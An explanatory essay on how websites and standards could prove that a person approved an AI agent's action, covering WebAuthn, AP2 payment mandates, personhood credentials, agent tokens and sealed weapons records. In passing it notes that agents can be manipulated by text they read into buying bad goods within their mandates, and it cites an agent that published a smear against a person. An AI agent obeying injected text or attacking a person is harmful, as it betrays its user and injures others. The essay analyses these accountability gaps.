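W3C distinguishes two checks. A test of *user presence* requires a simple gesture, usually a touch, and gives only a yes-or-no result. *User verification* requires something like a PIN or a fingerprint, and is meant to tell one user from another. If the landlord leaves a security key plugged into her laptop, anyone in the room can pass the user presence test.

Verification doesn't identify anyone by name. Two verified approvals with the same key indicate that the same user made both, but W3C warns that this "user" may be several people who share a device. If the landlord's husband has added his fingerprint to her phone, his approvals will look the same as hers.

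A website also has to ask for the stronger check. By default it only "prefers" verification, so a device that can't verify the user may report only a touch. W3C also allows devices that are made entirely of software or keep their keys on a server. A program with enough control over such a system might produce a signature without any touch. A website can ask for signed proof of the device's make and model, though passkeys that sync between devices often don't provide it.

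### Signing the exact action

An approval means little if the person doesn't know what they are approving. In 2022 an attacker with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to sign in to Uber's systems. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and according to Uber's account of the breach, the contractor eventually accepted one. A real person was present to approve the request, but someone else was signing in. Web Authentication makes this attack much harder because the signing device normally has to be near the computer that is signing in.

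An ordinary challenge is a random number unrelated to any action, so a signature over it would fit a refusal as well as an acceptance. The website can solve this by calculating the challenge from a new random number and the text of the action, such as "Refuse Dana Cole's application for Flat 2". If the landlord later denies approving the refusal, the website can produce the text and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the challenge and check it against the signature.

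The landlord also has to see that text. Her phone signs a code that she can't read, so a dishonest page or a hijacked laptop could display "Accept Dana Cole" while sending the phone the code for the refusal, and the signature would still be mathematically valid. The text therefore has to be displayed by something that neither the agent nor the website can alter, such as the browser or the phone's operating system. Another W3C specification, Secure Payment Confirmation, does this for payments. The browser shows the shop and the amount, and the device includes both in what it signs.

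### The same shoes, bought two ways

Companies have worked out the records in most detail for payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for sign-in standards. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats a purchase differently depending on whether the buyer is present to approve it.

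Every purchase needs two signed documents, called *mandates*. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the buyer is getting. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. A *closed* mandate covers one final order, while an *open* mandate only sets limits on an order that doesn't exist yet.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a $199 pair of gold trainers. If the buyer is present, the agent fills the basket and the shop signs the final order. A screen that no language model controls then shows the order to the buyer, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The approval produces closed mandates for that pair at that price from that shop.

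In the sample itself, the buyer leaves after approving open mandates for one pair of the same trainers from the same shop, at no more than $200. The mandates are valid for one hour. They include the agent's public key, so no other program can use them. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its key and presents both sets. The shop checks that the order fits the limits on the goods, and the payment companies check the limits on the money.

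| | Buyer present | Agent buys later |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approved | The final order, at $199 | One pair from this shop, up to $200, within an hour |
| Whose approval closes the sale | The buyer's | The agent's |
| What the shop receives | A closed mandate | An open mandate and a closed one |
| What the records can show | The buyer agreed to this order | The buyer agreed to limits, and this order was within them |

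The difference is therefore visible in the records. In the sample, the agent signed the payment 13 seconds after the open mandate was created, but the records would have had the same form if it had waited 50 minutes. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that a shop that wants more certainty can reject the open mandate as unresolved, which brings the buyer back to approve the final order.

### What the records prove in a dispute

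Suppose the buyer complains that the trainers are the wrong colour. If the buyer was present, the closed mandate contains the order that the shop signed, so it should be easy to see which colour the buyer approved. If the agent bought them later, who chose the colour depends on how tight the buyer's limits were. An open mandate can list a single product, in which case the buyer chose the trainers and the agent only chose when to buy them. It can also list fifty acceptable products and let the agent choose among them. A landlord's instructions to her agent can differ in the same way, since she might tell it to refuse anyone who can't move in before March or just ask it for somebody reliable.

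The shop may not be able to tell which kind of mandate it has. To protect the buyer's privacy, the agent reveals only the product it is buying, and the approval screen may add decoys to hide how many alternatives there were. The full mandate would show which kind it is, so somebody has to keep it. AP2 leaves it to others to set the rules for storing and retrieving these records and for using them to resolve disputes.

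Some requests are hard to write into a mandate. AP2's documentation includes the example of buying two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A program can easily check the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if somebody lists the acceptable seats or defines a new type of limit with an exact test. Otherwise the agent has to judge what counts as close, and the mandate can't show whether the buyer would have agreed.

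AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop outsiders from manipulating an agent through text it reads. The limits cap the damage, but an agent that a malicious website has tricked into buying bad tickets could still be acting within its mandate, and the buyer's signature would be just as valid.

A bigger weakness is that the buyer's own key may not have signed anything. AP2 lets the buyer's device or wallet sign with a credential from an independent issuer, but it also lets the company that provides the agent show the buyer the text, obtain consent and sign with the company's key. Judging by the label on the key, the sample for the trainers uses the second arrangement. If the buyer then says "I never approved this", the signature proves that the agent's provider vouched for the approval, but that provider might be the company the buyer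 blames for the mistake. An independent record of the fingerprint check would be better evidence.

All of this comes from specifications and samples. Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, found that AP2 was in early pilots as of 28 July 2026, with no verified third-party production deployment and no independent measurements. Card payments are no further along. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that shops, card networks and banks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. So there are no data yet on how often such records settle a dispute correctly.

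### One person, without a name

A website may want to know that a real person is behind an account without learning who it is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government office, checks in person that somebody is real and has not already enrolled, then gives them one credential. The design relies on AI systems being unable to turn up at an office or break modern encryption.

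A common way to protect privacy is to give the person a different pseudonym on each website:

pseudonym = hash(secret number, website's name)

The secret number never leaves the person's device. The website checks a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the number belongs to some valid credential without revealing anything else. A person always gets the same pseudonym on GitHub, but nobody can connect it to their pseudonym on a dating site.

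This would have been useful against the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. GitHub could have banned the operator's pseudonym without learning the operator's name, and the operator could not have evaded the ban by opening a new account. Moltbook could have limited each person to a few agents. But neither site would have known whether the person behind an account had anything to do with a particular post.

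People can also sell or lend their credentials. World, formerly Worldcoin, issues a credential of this kind after scanning a person's irises. Liao (2023) reported in TechCrunch's *Black market for Worldcoin credentials pops up in China* that buyers in China were getting verified credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for about $30. This shows that a market existed, but not what share of credentials were sold. Each sold credential still corresponded to a unique person, but someone else was using it.

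Even when its holder is honest, a credential provides very little evidence about who took a later action. If the landlord proves in January that she is a person and then connects her agent to the account, the account will still pass in June. If the website asked her to prove it again every 30 days, an agent that runs every half hour would still run 1,440 times between checks. To cover every action, the website would need a new proof each time, which would be much the same as asking for a signature from her phone.

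### Linking an agent to a person

Other proposals give the agent a credential that links it to its operator. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues suggest extending the systems that people already use to sign in to one service through another. The agent would carry one token that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and one that records what the user allows the agent to do.

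There is demand for something like this. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis", because current logs are designed on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each action. The head of the FIDO Alliance wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how to confirm it.

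Shambaugh did not know whom to hold responsible for the smear, but with such tokens a victim would. However, if the landlord's token allows her agent to "manage applications", the token will be attached to the refusal whether or not she read the application.

### Agents that identify themselves

The reverse approach is to require disclosure of machines, so that people can assume anything undisclosed is human. Some laws already do this in part. Since August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned bots that deceive people online to sell them something or influence their vote.

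Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposed a more technical measure, requiring any autonomous agent to produce a cryptographic token on request. The token would identify the agent as artificial and name the product. If the agent learns, the token would also encode its ownership and training history. The proposal raises two problems that have become more pressing since. It is unclear whether a customer service worker should produce a token if a chatbot turns their few words into polished prose. People might also pretend to be bots to escape blame, as one of Shambaugh's readers feared.

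A missing token is weak evidence that a person was involved, because the operators with the most to hide are the least likely to comply. Nor does a token prove that nobody was involved, since a landlord who makes the decision herself and has an agent send the email would produce the same token as a landlord who has never heard of the applicant.

Tokens and signatures can also come from ordinary programs that only claim to be agents. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) therefore look for evidence that a language model took part in an interaction. Their test, a sort of reversed CAPTCHA, is meant to stop simple scripts from flooding services built for agents. The service generates a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words about invented people or things and asks a question that requires understanding it. Because the service made up the facts, it already has the answer.

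Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly on average, and the weakest answered 85%. Two rule-based scripts answered 21% and 4%. A service could ask three questions in a row. If errors are independent, the better script would pass all three about 1% of the time and an average model 90%, but the weakest model only 61%.

The models' typical response times were between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need more than three minutes to read a report of average length, so a correct answer within ten seconds is good evidence that a model helped, though a person may also have been present. Xu and Li also point out that a client can use a model to pass the test and then switch to a script, so the result applies only to the moment of the test, much like a personhood credential.

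They also tried to tell people, scripts and agents apart by how they used a shopping website. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and none mistook a human visit for an automated one. However, the 24 human visits came from only four people. If one person's visits tend to look alike, the effective sample is four, and getting all four right is compatible with misjudging up to about half of all people. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only show who was operating the website, so it would classify a visit as an agent's even if a buyer had told the agent exactly which mouse to order.

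Xu and Li's proposed scoring rule is less careful than the rest of their paper. It gives full marks to any client that either passes a challenge or presents a verified declaration that it is an agent, even though they explain that a script can use an authenticated identity.

### Records of human control over weapons

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that armed forces keep a record of each attack showing that a person controlled it, including what the operator saw and did. States would not routinely hand over these records because they contain military secrets, but they could deposit a hash of each one with an international body soon after the attack. If somebody later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the state could release the record, and inspectors could recalculate the hash to check that nobody had changed it.

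The hash can't show that the record was honest when the state made it, or that the state recorded every attack. A military that wanted to cheat could stage the operator's part before depositing anything. Frequent deposits with short deadlines would make this harder because the military would have less time to invent a consistent story.

Even an honest record might show that a person gave an approval very little thought. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham for *Lavender* (+972 Magazine, 2024) that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this and said its analysts examine each target independently. Sealed records could show how long each officer took and which files were open, but as with Cigna's doctors, spending longer on a review would not prove that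 the officer had done it carefully.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If the rules require human control, the drafters will have to decide what evidence of that control a state must keep. They have no public test of sealed attack records to guide them.

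### Agreeing to a text without reading it

W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes "reading and understanding prompts". Devices can detect a touch or a fingerprint but cannot measure whether the person read, understood and agreed to the prompt, so the website infers this.

A person can sign an approval without reading what it covers. In *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Under its terms of service, users would give up their first-born child as payment, and the network would share their data with their employers. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would take about 15 minutes to read. Nearly all of them agreed, and 98% missed those clauses. If they had agreed using a passkey, each approval would have carried a valid signature over the whole text.

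There seems to be no field study of how often people read a prompt such as "Pay $199 to Demo Merchant" before approving the payment with a passkey. They probably read it more often than they read terms of service, because it is one line and concerns their own money. Trials have measured other things, such as speed. When the payments company Stripe tested an early version of Secure Payment Confirmation in 2021, buyers finished the check about three times as fast as with one-time passcodes. Shops want a faster check, but it also gives buyers less time to notice a wrong amount.

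A verified signature over a text that a trusted screen displayed is strong evidence that the device's user was present and agreed to that text. How useful this evidence is depends on how much detail the text gives. If the letting website asks the landlord to sign "Refuse application 37", her fingerprint shows only that she agreed to refuse someone. If the text is instead "Refuse Dana Cole, who can move in on 1 March and has two good references", she could hardly claim that nobody had told her about the references. But neither signature would show whether she had compared Dana Cole with the other applicants or just wanted to clear the notification.
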